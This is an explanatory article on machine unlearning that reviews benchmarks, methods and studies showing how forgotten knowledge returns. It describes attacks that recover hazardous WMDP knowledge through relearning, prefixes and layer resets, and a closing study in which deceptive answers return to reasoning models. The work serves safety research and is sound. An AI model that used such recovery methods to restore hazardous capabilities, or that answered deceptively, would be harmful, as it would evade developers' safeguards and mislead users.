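# How unlearned knowledge returns in language and image models: relearning, quantization and prompting

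## What unlearning does and what counts as recovery

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. Language models and image generators train on text and pictures from the web, including material a developer may later want to remove, such as a private person's address, the text of a novel, a living painter's style, or laboratory knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The developer collects samples of the unwanted material in a *forget set* and samples of what the model should keep in a *retain set*. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers set during training, until the model fails on the forget set but still performs on the retain set. The model's performance on everything outside the forget set is its *utility*.

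A model that no longer gives an answer after unlearning may still contain the information needed to produce it. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by training a model a little further, storing its weights at lower precision, and changing the prompt. The significance of these results depends on how unlearning changed the model and how researchers measure recovery.

### Why developers unlearn, and why they do not retrain

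Privacy law was the first motive for unlearning research. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, take this right to cover information in a model's training samples. The second motive is copyright, since a model that has memorized a novel can output passages of it. The third is to remove hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model without the relevant biology or hacking knowledge stays safe even after a user gets past its refusals.

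These motives require different kinds of unlearning. A privacy request covers particular records, and the forget set can list them all. A developer worried about weapons wants to remove a whole field of knowledge but has only samples of it. For this reason, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning. They also warn that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it keeps. Even for privacy, they see a mismatch between the law, which treats deletion as a yes-or-no matter, and existing checks on a model, which give only probabilities.

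The sure way to meet any of these demands is to remove the forget set from the training data and retrain from scratch. The resulting model is the *reference model*, and unlearning succeeds if the unlearned model behaves like it. Retraining a large language model for every deletion request is expensive. The same is true of image generators, and Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) add in *Receler* that filtering images before retraining can still leave a visual concept only partly removed. Developers therefore modify the finished model instead.

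### The test beds

Four test beds supply most of the forget sets in this literature. One is *Who's Harry Potter* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), where the task is to make a language model forget the Harry Potter novels and the method is to fine-tune it on text that replaces the true details with plausible substitutes.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented author profiles with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers teach a model all 200 and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Since the authors do not exist, the model cannot have read about them elsewhere, and researchers can make a reference model with a short fine-tuning run on only the remaining profiles. TOFU's *forget quality* is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's outputs with the reference model's. Zhang, Lin and colleagues treat a value above 0.05, where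 the test finds no significant difference, as meaningful forgetting.

MUSE uses two sets of real text, one of BBC news articles and one of the Harry Potter books. It scores word-for-word repetition separately from answers to questions about the content, and also checks whether the model reveals signs of what it was trained on.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, with four options per question. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions; an earlier count was 4,157. The questions cover precursors to the truly dangerous material and topics closely related to it, but the developers left out that material itself. Li and colleagues say that a low score suggests the model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not show that the model could combine what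 it knows to do so. Multiple choice is a coarse measure, but the benchmark is still used, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

### Four methods for language models

Most methods minimize a sum of two terms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the common objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[L_{\text{forget}}(y\mid x;\theta)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[L_{\text{retain}}(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

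where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets, and $x$ and $y$ for a prompt and its answer. The forget loss is high while the model still shows the unwanted knowledge. The retain loss is high when it does badly on what it should keep, and $\alpha$ sets how much the second counts against the first.

**Gradient ascent** is the oldest idea and has no retain term. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, so that the correct text becomes more probable. Gradient ascent takes steps in the opposite direction on the forget set:

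$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

with $\eta$ the step size. The hope is that walking uphill undoes the earlier walk downhill. The trouble is that the loss has no ceiling. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' TOFU runs the model moved briefly towards the reference model, then went past it, and ended up printing gibberish with its utility near zero. They call this catastrophic collapse. Their explanation is that the push does not weaken once an example is forgotten: in a simple classifier the gradient on such an example keeps a constant size, so every further step does as much damage as the last. The method has survived all the same, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) still counts it among the most widely adopted.

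**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set, so that the model minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

A common variant replaces the second term with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on retain-set text. Either version preserves much more of the model's utility than gradient ascent alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite a MUSE result in which the model lost nearly all its utility under gradient ascent, but only 18% when the training included a utility constraint. Such constraints slow the collapse but don't prevent it. On the smallest TOFU task, forget quality under gradient difference peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply, much as it did under plain gradient ascent.

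**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) is Zhang, Lin and colleagues' remedy. It comes from a technique for training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps only the rejected half: each forget-set answer is one the model should make less likely. As *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out, the developer need not specify what the model should say instead. With $p_0$ for the original model's probabilities, the loss is

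$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, example by example, by a weight

$$w = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}.$$

At the start $p_\theta = p_0$ and the weight is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to about 0.18 when the probability of an answer has dropped to a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.02 when it has dropped to a hundredth. Examples that the model has already forgotten therefore contribute little to further updates. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. In a logistic-regression model, Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent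 but only logarithmically under NPO.

In experiments on making Llama-2-7B-chat forget 10% of the TOFU authors, only NPO with a retain loss got above the 0.05 mark while keeping most of the model's utility. The resulting model answered questions about those authors in fluent sentences of the usual pattern but with the wrong facts, roughly as a model that had never seen them would.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on *activations*, the vectors that each layer of the network passes to the next. It picks a random unit vector $u$ once, holds it fixed, and trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text land on a scaled-up copy of that vector:

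$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\big\rVert^2\right], \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\big\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer for the token (word or word-piece) $t$, $h_0(t)$ is the original model's activation at the same place, $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $c$ sets the scale. Later layers then receive large, meaningless activations when the subject is hazardous and ordinary activations otherwise. RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, so all later layers keep their original weights.

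On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Average accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test in 57 subjects, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. Accuracy fell much more on MMLU's virology and computer-security questions, which the model was supposed to remain able to answer.

### Erasing a concept from an image generator

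During training, a text-to-image diffusion model learns to predict the noise that is gradually added to a picture, as *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. To make a new picture, the model starts from random noise and removes some of the noise it predicts at each step until an image remains. The prompt guides every step through a text encoder, which turns the words into vectors. *TRACE* (2025) describes how these vectors enter the network through *cross-attention* layers. In such a layer, each region of the unfinished picture produces a query, and each word produces a key and a value. The better a region's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value is added to the region. Two weight matrices compute the keys and values from the text, so they control how each word affects the picture.

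Concept erasure is unlearning for image diffusion models. The developer changes the model so that it no longer draws a chosen object, style or kind of content. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) finds that several methods are based on a simple recipe, which is to train the model until its noise prediction for the concept matches its prediction for a neutral prompt such as "a photo".

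Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, pushes past neutral. A frozen copy of the original model makes two noise predictions for the same half-finished picture $x_t$, one with the concept $c$ as prompt and one with no prompt. The difference between them is what the concept contributes at that step. ESD subtracts this contribution from the unprompted prediction and uses the result as the training target:

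$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_0(x_t,t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_0(x_t,t)\big]$$

where $\eta$ now sets the strength of the push. After fine-tuning, naming the concept steers the picture away from it. The method needs no images of the concept, only its name; to erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues used the artist's name as the prompt and trained for 1,000 steps. The *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* project page distinguishes a narrow version, ESD-x, from ESD-u, which alters parameters that do not depend on the prompt and erases more broadly. In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues presented the erasure as permanent, beyond circumvention even by someone who holds the weights. Later attacks put that claim to the test.

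Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, involves no training at all. It rewrites the key and value matrices in one calculation. Let $W_{\text{old}}$ be such a matrix, $c_i$ the text vectors of the concepts to erase (the set $E$) and $c_j$ those of the concepts to preserve (the set $P$). UCE looks for the new matrix $W$ that minimizes

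$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

where $v_i^*$ is the old matrix's output for a substitute. For an object, according to *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), the substitute is the empty prompt. This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E} v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P} W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P} c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

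After the edit, "airplane" has the same effect as an empty prompt, and the preserved words work nearly as before. The edit doesn't change the part of the network that turns the signals from these words into a picture. Huang and colleagues object that such an edit cuts only the link from particular words, so a model edited to remove "car" may still draw jeeps, because nothing in the edit connects jeeps to cars.

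*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure method may work. It may make the model less likely to generate the concept at all, or it may only interfere with the internal guidance that leads the model to the concept. In the second case, the model might still be able to generate the same picture by another route.

### What an attacker can do

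Whether a route to recovery matters depends on who can use it. At the lowest *access level*, a person can only send inputs and read the outputs, sometimes with the probabilities of the possible answers. At the next level, a customer can fine-tune a company's model through a service by uploading examples for the company to train on, then use the result without holding the weights. At the highest level, the person has the weights, as anyone does with a model released for download, and can retrain them, compress them or intervene in the activations. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, use the security terms black-box, gray-box and white-box. Their gray-box level matches the middle level here only loosely, since it covers an adversary who knows the model's architecture or knows that it has undergone unlearning.

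*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) greatly reduced the hardware needed for fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to the original, giving $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million numbers, thin matrices of width 8 have 65,536 in total, about 0.4% as many. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used LoRA to fine-tune unlearned models on as few as five examples.

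Li and colleagues designed RMU for models that users can reach only through a company's service, so one could call an attack on the weights unfair. Łucki and colleagues grant that the original threat model was narrower, but they defend the wider test because it reveals whether the knowledge is still in the weights, regardless of who can access them, and because strong models with public weights are now common. Their defense is good for anyone asking what unlearning does to a model, but weaker for a company that wants to know what its own customers can extract through a text box.

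### Removed, hidden or broken

An unlearned model that scores 25% on WMDP could be in one of three conditions. The knowledge may be *removed*, so that the model matches the reference model. It may be *hidden*, meaning that it is still in the weights but the usual prompts don't elicit it. Or the model may be *broken*, failing these questions because it fails at most things. Zhang, Lin and colleagues note that a model that answers "I don't know" to every question has forgotten perfectly by some measures.

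Utility tests catch a model that is broken throughout. RMU is an awkward case because it deliberately breaks the model in one area. The model produces gibberish when asked about hazardous biology but behaves nearly as it did before on everything else. The reference model would presumably answer a virology question fluently but incorrectly.

It is harder to tell whether knowledge has been hidden or removed. An attack that recovers knowledge without teaching the model anything new proves that the knowledge was still there, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it was gone, because a different attack might recover it. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the activations of a model unlearned with RMU. The classifiers did little better than chance, and they concluded that RMU does more than mask what the model knows. Łucki and colleagues used other tools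 to recover most of the knowledge from the same kind of model and concluded that RMU mainly obscures it. An attack that involves training may also have taught the model the facts again, and checking for this requires a separate test on forgotten facts that were left out of the attacker's data.

Shankar and colleagues use a scale rather than a sharp divide. It runs from suppressing behaviour, through weakening internal representations, to true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a reference model. They find that none of the method families they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

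### The recovered share

Attacks differ in the models and tests they use, so raw scores are hard to compare. The *recovered share* expresses how much of what unlearning took away an attack gave back:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score after attack} - \text{score after unlearning}}{\text{original score} - \text{score after unlearning}}$$

Suppose a model answers 65% of WMDP questions correctly before unlearning, 30% after unlearning, and 51% after an attack. Unlearning removed 35 percentage points and the attack restored 21, so the recovered share is 21 ÷ 35, or 60%.

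Dividing 51 by 65 gives 78%, which overstates the recovery because both accuracies include lucky guesses. With four options, a model with no knowledge of the subject still gets about 25% right, which is 38% of the original accuracy. If a model can answer a fraction $k$ of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. On that assumption, the invented model could answer 53% of the questions without guessing at first, 7% after unlearning and 35% after the attack. The recovered share computed from these figures is again 60%, because the allowance for guessing cancels out.

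The 25% guessing floor no longer cancels out of the formula when a model scores below it. A damaged model that favours one letter, or avoids the correct one, might score 17%. An attack that lifts it to 25% has restored only random guessing, yet the formula gives a recovered share of 8 ÷ 48, or 17%. In such cases 25% should replace the score after unlearning, which brings the share to zero.

The share is also unreliable when unlearning lowers the score only slightly. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score by 32.5 points but its cybersecurity score by only 15.8, from 44.0% to 28.2%. A two-point error in the score after an attack therefore changes the recovered share by 6 percentage points in biology and 13 in cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues found the same narrow gap in cybersecurity and based their main results on biology.

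Even a large recovery in multiple-choice accuracy does not mean that the model is useful again. Łucki and colleagues found prefixes, strings placed before a question, that restored much of the accuracy a model had lost through RMU when they took its most probable letter as its answer. In conversation, the same model often gave wrong and overconfident answers.

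## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

To test for relearning, researchers first unlearn the forget set and confirm that the model fails a set of test questions. They then choose a fine-tuning text, the *relearn set*, that does not contain the answers. They train the model on this text, often for only a few dozen steps, and ask the same questions again. If the model now answers correctly and the relearn set did not give the answers away, the information must have survived in the weights.

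Some early experiments fine-tuned models on text that contained the answers to the test questions. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it who Harry's friends are. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out this flaw in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* and designed their own study to avoid it. Their attacker has neither the original model nor the whole forget set, and only needs to be able to fine-tune the model, either with direct access to the weights or through a company's service. The relearn set comes either from one part of the forget set, while the test covers a separate part, or from public text on the same subject.

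### Titles, names and passages that came back

For the TOFU experiment, Hu and colleagues took Phi-1.5, a small language model that had learned the TOFU profiles, and used gradient ascent to unlearn the 200 question-answer pairs about 10 of the fictitious authors. The relearn set named one book by each author, and they tested the model on the others. For Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the relearn set mentioned *Promise by the Seine*, and the title to recover was *Le Petit Sultan*. The unlearned model output "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of relearning, it output the correct title, which was not in the relearn set.

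As a control, Hu and colleagues trained a copy of Phi-1.5 that had no earlier training on the TOFU authors on the same relearn set. This copy produced none of the missing titles, while the unlearned model had a success rate of 40% after 30 steps. With ten authors, that is only a handful of answers, but a model is unlikely to guess a title like *Le Petit Sultan* by chance. Near misses counted as failures, as when the model once produced "The Whispering Heart" for *The Whisper of Hearts*.

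Hu and colleagues tested whether relearning could recover the name of a Harry Potter character. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on text from the novels, quiz questions and fan discussions, then made the model unlearn this material using the method from *Who's Harry Potter*. For relearning, they used one of the books with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When they asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the relearned model answered "Hermione Granger".

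In both experiments, the success rate passed 70% when the researchers stopped unlearning after only a few steps. The more steps they ran, the harder it became to recover the missing words.

Hu and colleagues used public text in their third experiment. They unlearned the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material from two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. For relearning, they picked 15 test questions, found public articles on the things these questions mention, and had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background. They used GPT-4 again to remove anything that answered a question. They then put 70 WMDP questions to the models without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning, which was close to the original model's level.

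Hu and colleagues repeated the test on Zephyr with unlearning done through LoRA. The original model's average was 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered it to 1.67, and relearning through ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 5.2, recovering 83% of the loss. The recovery was 85% for gradient difference and 83% for NPO.

These grades are weaker evidence than the book titles. GPT-4 gave higher grades to replies that addressed the question, and a rambling essay on the risks and benefits of smart homes earned a 6. This experiment also lacks a control like the one for TOFU, because both models learned the subject in pre-training and there is no copy of either that didn't.

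With RMU, relearning restored most of Zephyr's lost multiple-choice accuracy but little of its ability to write answers. Accuracy rose from 30.9% to 48.1%, against 51.8% originally, which is a recovered share of 83%. The grade for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, a share of 9%, and most replies just repeated one token. When Hu and colleagues set the weights of the layer that RMU had corrupted to zero before relearning, the recovered share fell to 45% on multiple choice but rose to 73% on written answers. To do this, an attacker needs the weights and must know which layer to reset.

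Fine-tuning on related facts can also bring back whole passages. Hu and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-chat memorize eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, unlearned them, and then fine-tuned the model on general facts about the three main characters. Given the first half of an 80-word extract, the relearned model sometimes continued it word for word. As a control, they trained the plain pre-trained model on the same facts. The overlap between its output and the true continuations barely changed, from 0.145 to 0.141 on a scale from 0 to 1.

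### Shared subject or shared sentence form

Hu and colleagues thought that relearning works through association, so bringing back one piece of information should also bring back another that often occurred with it in training. They tested this with a model that had memorized lists of common first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark". After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, 17 steps of relearning made the model produce "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test. The model did so in 23% of tests when the pair had occurred three times, and in none when it had occurred once.

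The choice of relearn text also affected how much knowledge returned. English lists ending in "Anthony" brought back the pair in 100% of tests, lists of women's names in 20%, and gibberish in 9%. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish, so the word alone was not enough. After unlearning by gradient ascent, relevant background text in English raised accuracy on WMDP multiple-choice questions from 24.7% to 47.8%, and similar text in German raised it to 43.8%. Gibberish raised it only to 25.1%.

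*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that pairs each forget set with three relearn sets, which differ in how closely they relate to it. For Harry Potter trivia, the closest set describes Harry himself, the middle one covers wizards and magic in general, and the most distant is 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. Relearning on the closer sets brought back more of the unlearned knowledge.

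Yoon, Hong and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (ICLR 2026). They argue that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared subject. They first object to the comparison in *BLUR*. The three relearn sets differ in size, and each model trained for one pass through its set, so a model with a larger set received more updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single reading at the end can miss the peak. Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and reported the best score along the way. The middle sets then did nearly as well as the closest ones, and on Harry Potter even Lorem Ipsum did about as well as text about Harry. Using the best score means that one lucky reading counts as recovery, but it treats all the sets alike.

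They then ran a direct test on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat. From the 10 forgotten authors they took the questions that ask for an author's full name, such as the name of the writer born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One relearn set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born or which prizes they won. The other asked for full names in the same form of words, but about authors the model was meant to keep. To measure how alike two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ are on the surface, Yoon and colleagues used

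$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is the length of a sentence. Identical sentences score 1. The same-form set averaged 0.45 against the test questions and the same-author set 0.23.

To check that neither set gave the names away, they also trained a reference model that had only ever learned the other 190 authors. The share of full names each model produced was as follows:

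| Model and relearn set | 11 steps | 23 steps | 35 steps | 47 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, either set | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unlearned model, same authors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unlearned model, same question form | 20% | 80% | 70% | 70% |

Surprisingly, the model in the middle row did not produce the authors' names, even though it was trained on questions about the same authors that contained those names. Training on text with none of the names restored most of them. The same pattern appeared with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB alternates between pushing the model away from its original predictions on the forget set and keeping it close to them on the retain set. It made the names disappear soonest, and relearning restored them completely.

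The result doesn't depend on measuring similarity by counting character changes. Yoon and colleagues also measured it by sequences of parts of speech and by grammatical trees. The 190 most similar examples under each of the three measures brought back 60% to 80% of the names.

TOFU suits this hypothesis well because its questions follow a few fixed patterns and the model learned about the authors from those same questions. So Yoon and colleagues turned to knowledge from pre-training. They unlearned Harry Potter trivia from Llama-2-7B, then relearned on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo's birthday or Gandalf's signature spell. The grades for Harry Potter answers returned to their original level and sometimes exceeded it. Relearning on prose about Harry had little effect, although the prose wholly or partly answered five of the ten test questions. However, the trivia consists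 of short questions and answers, while the prose consists of paragraphs. Because Llama-2-7B is not a chat model, some of the gain may come from practice at answering trivia questions, which would also explain grades above the original level.

Yoon and colleagues addressed this problem in another experiment. The forget set was scientific prose and the test consisted of questions, so a relearn set could resemble one without resembling the other. The target passage described an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure. They made one relearn set by replacing the key terms in the passage's sentences with nonsense, and another by writing nonsense questions in the form of the test. The altered sentences brought back nearly everything after about 24 steps, and the nonsense questions brought back much less. Practice at the test format therefore can't fully explain the recovery. However, the test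 had only five questions, and the altered sentences kept the enzyme's name, so they still shared a little of the passage's subject.

Yoon and colleagues explain their findings by arguing that unlearning suppresses the stock phrasing of answers more than the facts in them. An answer about an author has a stock part, "The full name of the author is", and a specific part, the name. As unlearning went on, the model's loss rose faster on the stock part. Questions and answers in the forget set repeat the same phrases, so unlearning mostly affects those phrases. The model loses the ability to begin the answer but still has much of the information needed to finish it. When the researchers supplied the stock opening in the prompt, the unlearned model completed it with the right name in about 90% of cases, without any fine-tuning. Relearning on questions of the same form restores the opening, and the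 model can then supply the name. They also report that fine-tuning on same-form text changes the weights in nearly the same direction as fine-tuning on the forgotten examples would.

Their case is strong for TOFU but weaker in general. In *BLUR*, the average similarity between relearn sets and forgotten material ranges only from 0.18 to 0.23, too little variation to explain much. German text on the forgotten subject restored nearly as much WMDP accuracy as English text, although it shares few character strings with the English forget set. Shared subject matter can evidently restore knowledge too, at least when the forget set is ordinary prose rather than a list of near-identical questions.

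Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can screen uploads for text about a person the model was made to forget, but that screen will miss questions about other people that use the same wording.

### Varying the wording of the forget set

If repeated wording causes the weakness, varying the wording should reduce it. Yoon and colleagues used a technique they call syntactic diversification, in which GPT-4o rewrote each name question in several ways. For example, "What is the full name of the author born in…" might become a remark about a writer born in a certain city on a certain day, followed by a request for the name. They discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. The average similarity to the relearn questions fell from 0.45 to 0.22. They then used gradient ascent to make the model unlearn the rewritten set.

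Recovery came later and was weaker, and no names returned after 50 steps of unlearning. The loss on the stock phrases and on the names now rose together. Supplying the opening of the answer no longer helped much either. The model completed it correctly 30% of the time after 25 steps of unlearning and never after that. Llama-3-8B did the rewriting nearly as well as GPT-4o, so the method doesn't need an expensive model.

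The model with the rewritten forget set also forgot in fewer steps, so it was damaged less. On questions about real authors, its combined score for accuracy and confidence was 0.49, compared with 0.40 after ordinary unlearning. On the retain set it was 0.31, compared with 0.16. The retain-set result is still poor, as the model gave the correct answers an average probability of only 0.06. But since this model was the less damaged of the two, greater damage can't explain its resistance.

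Yoon and colleagues tested the remedy with the same relearn questions as before. An attacker who guessed that the developer had varied the wording could vary the relearn set to match. Some data also can't be reworded. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) deals with knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". A triple has only one form, and a forgotten triple has exactly the same structure as the neighbouring triples that are kept, so the paper looks for a defence in how the model stores facts.

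### Whether unrelated text is enough

Evidence conflicts on whether fine-tuning on unrelated text restores unlearned knowledge. Hu and colleagues found that gibberish did not restore it on WMDP, and *Beyond Forgetting* reports that a few relevant samples restored knowledge while irrelevant ones did not. But Lorem Ipsum did restore it in the rerun of the Harry Potter experiment. Łucki and colleagues recovered hazardous knowledge with ten examples from the retain set. Yoon and colleagues cite a case from Deeb and Roger in which fine-tuning on chemistry questions brought back forgotten business knowledge.

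The results conflict partly because "unrelated" can mean different in subject or different in layout. Chemistry and business questions from the same exam benchmark differ in subject but share a layout, and according to Yoon and colleagues, the layout matters, not the subject. The studies also used different measures. Hu and colleagues scored the gibberish test by multiple choice, where the model has to pick the right option. The Lorem Ipsum result is based on how many words an answer shares with the original model's answer, and a fluent wrong answer can share many of them.

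How well unlearning survives fine-tuning also depends on the unlearning method. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning the unlearned models on either a sample of the forget set or an unrelated task. Methods such as NPO, which work on output probabilities, generally held up better against forget-set samples, while methods such as RMU, which disturb activations, held up better against unrelated tasks. A developer who runs only one of these tests could therefore choose a method that is weak against the other kind of fine-tuning.

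Two theoretical studies suggest that training on either related or unrelated material can restore forgotten knowledge. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how training on related text can raise the probability of forgotten answers that the text never mentions. This account covers facts learned through fine-tuning, as in TOFU, but not facts learned in pre-training. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks small enough to read as sets of logical clauses. Training on unrelated clauses could restore an erased one by moving the weights back along the path they took during erasure.

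### Steps, learning rate and depth

Relearning for longer can recover less of the unlearned knowledge. In the *Le Petit Sultan* example, the model gave a nonsense title after 15 steps, the right one after 30, and "Promise by the River Algiers" after 48, when it had begun to copy the title in its training text. Across the TOFU test, the success rate was 40% after 30 steps, 30% after 48 and 20% after 60. Hu and colleagues saw a decline beyond 40 steps no matter how far they had taken unlearning. The Harry Potter model followed the same pattern over more steps, naming Hermione Granger after 400 and Dolores Umbridge after 1,600. An experimenter who tests only at the end of training can mistake this overfitting for successful unlearning.

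The number of steps is also hard to interpret without the learning rate. Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn WMDP from Zephyr at a rate of 0.0000002, then relearned it at 0.00001, a rate 50 times as high. They used AdamW, an optimizer in which the learning rate largely determines how far the weights move in one step, so one step of relearning could move them about as far as 50 steps of unlearning. Fine-tuning that takes little time and data is therefore not necessarily a small change to the model. Relearning doesn't require a large difference in rates, though. In their main TOFU runs, Yoon and colleagues used the same rate for both stages, and most of the names still returned.

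They also found that LoRA brought back the names faster than full fine-tuning in models that had been unlearned by updating all the weights, although LoRA trains far fewer parameters. But they ran LoRA at 50 times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. LoRA commonly needs a higher rate, and the comparison does show that training few parameters is enough to bring the names back, but not that it is what makes the attack effective.

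Deeper unlearning makes knowledge harder to restore in most of these experiments. Yoon and colleagues found that after enough steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on text about the same authors no longer restored any TOFU names, but fine-tuning on questions of the same form still did after 50 steps. Each further step also does more damage to the rest of the model, so a model can appear to resist relearning because it is broken.

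*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much accuracy returned on WMDP biology and cybersecurity. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little because they had hardly unlearned anything, and others because their general behaviour had collapsed. Ranking the versions only by how little accuracy they regained would be misleading, because it would place both kinds of failure above RMU.

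Yoon and colleagues trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors. The names disappeared sooner than under gradient ascent or NPO, but they returned almost completely within a few steps of relearning. Refusal training changes a model's behaviour only superficially, so a little further training undoes it.

### Reasoning and multimodal models

Most experiments so far used models with one to eight billion parameters, several of them from 2023. Work from 2026 tests other kinds of model, but much of it uses an easier attack that trains on the forgotten material itself. For example, *BLADE* (2026) proposes a new unlearning method and reports that one pass over the TOFU forget set weakened both that method and a competing one. A reference model would also learn at least some facts about TOFU's fictional authors from such training, so only a held-out-facts test,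 which uses forgotten facts absent from the training data, could show recovery.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) studies the unlearning of deceptive answers, a behaviour more than a kind of knowledge, in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The attackers retrained the models on pairs of prompts and deceptive answers from the forget set, then measured how often the models answered held-out questions deceptively. With one version of the method, the rate was only 2% to 3% after ten pairs but 88% after 25, so a test that stopped at ten pairs would have missed the return of the behaviour. In another run, on the model QwQ, the rate was 72.5% after 50 pairs.

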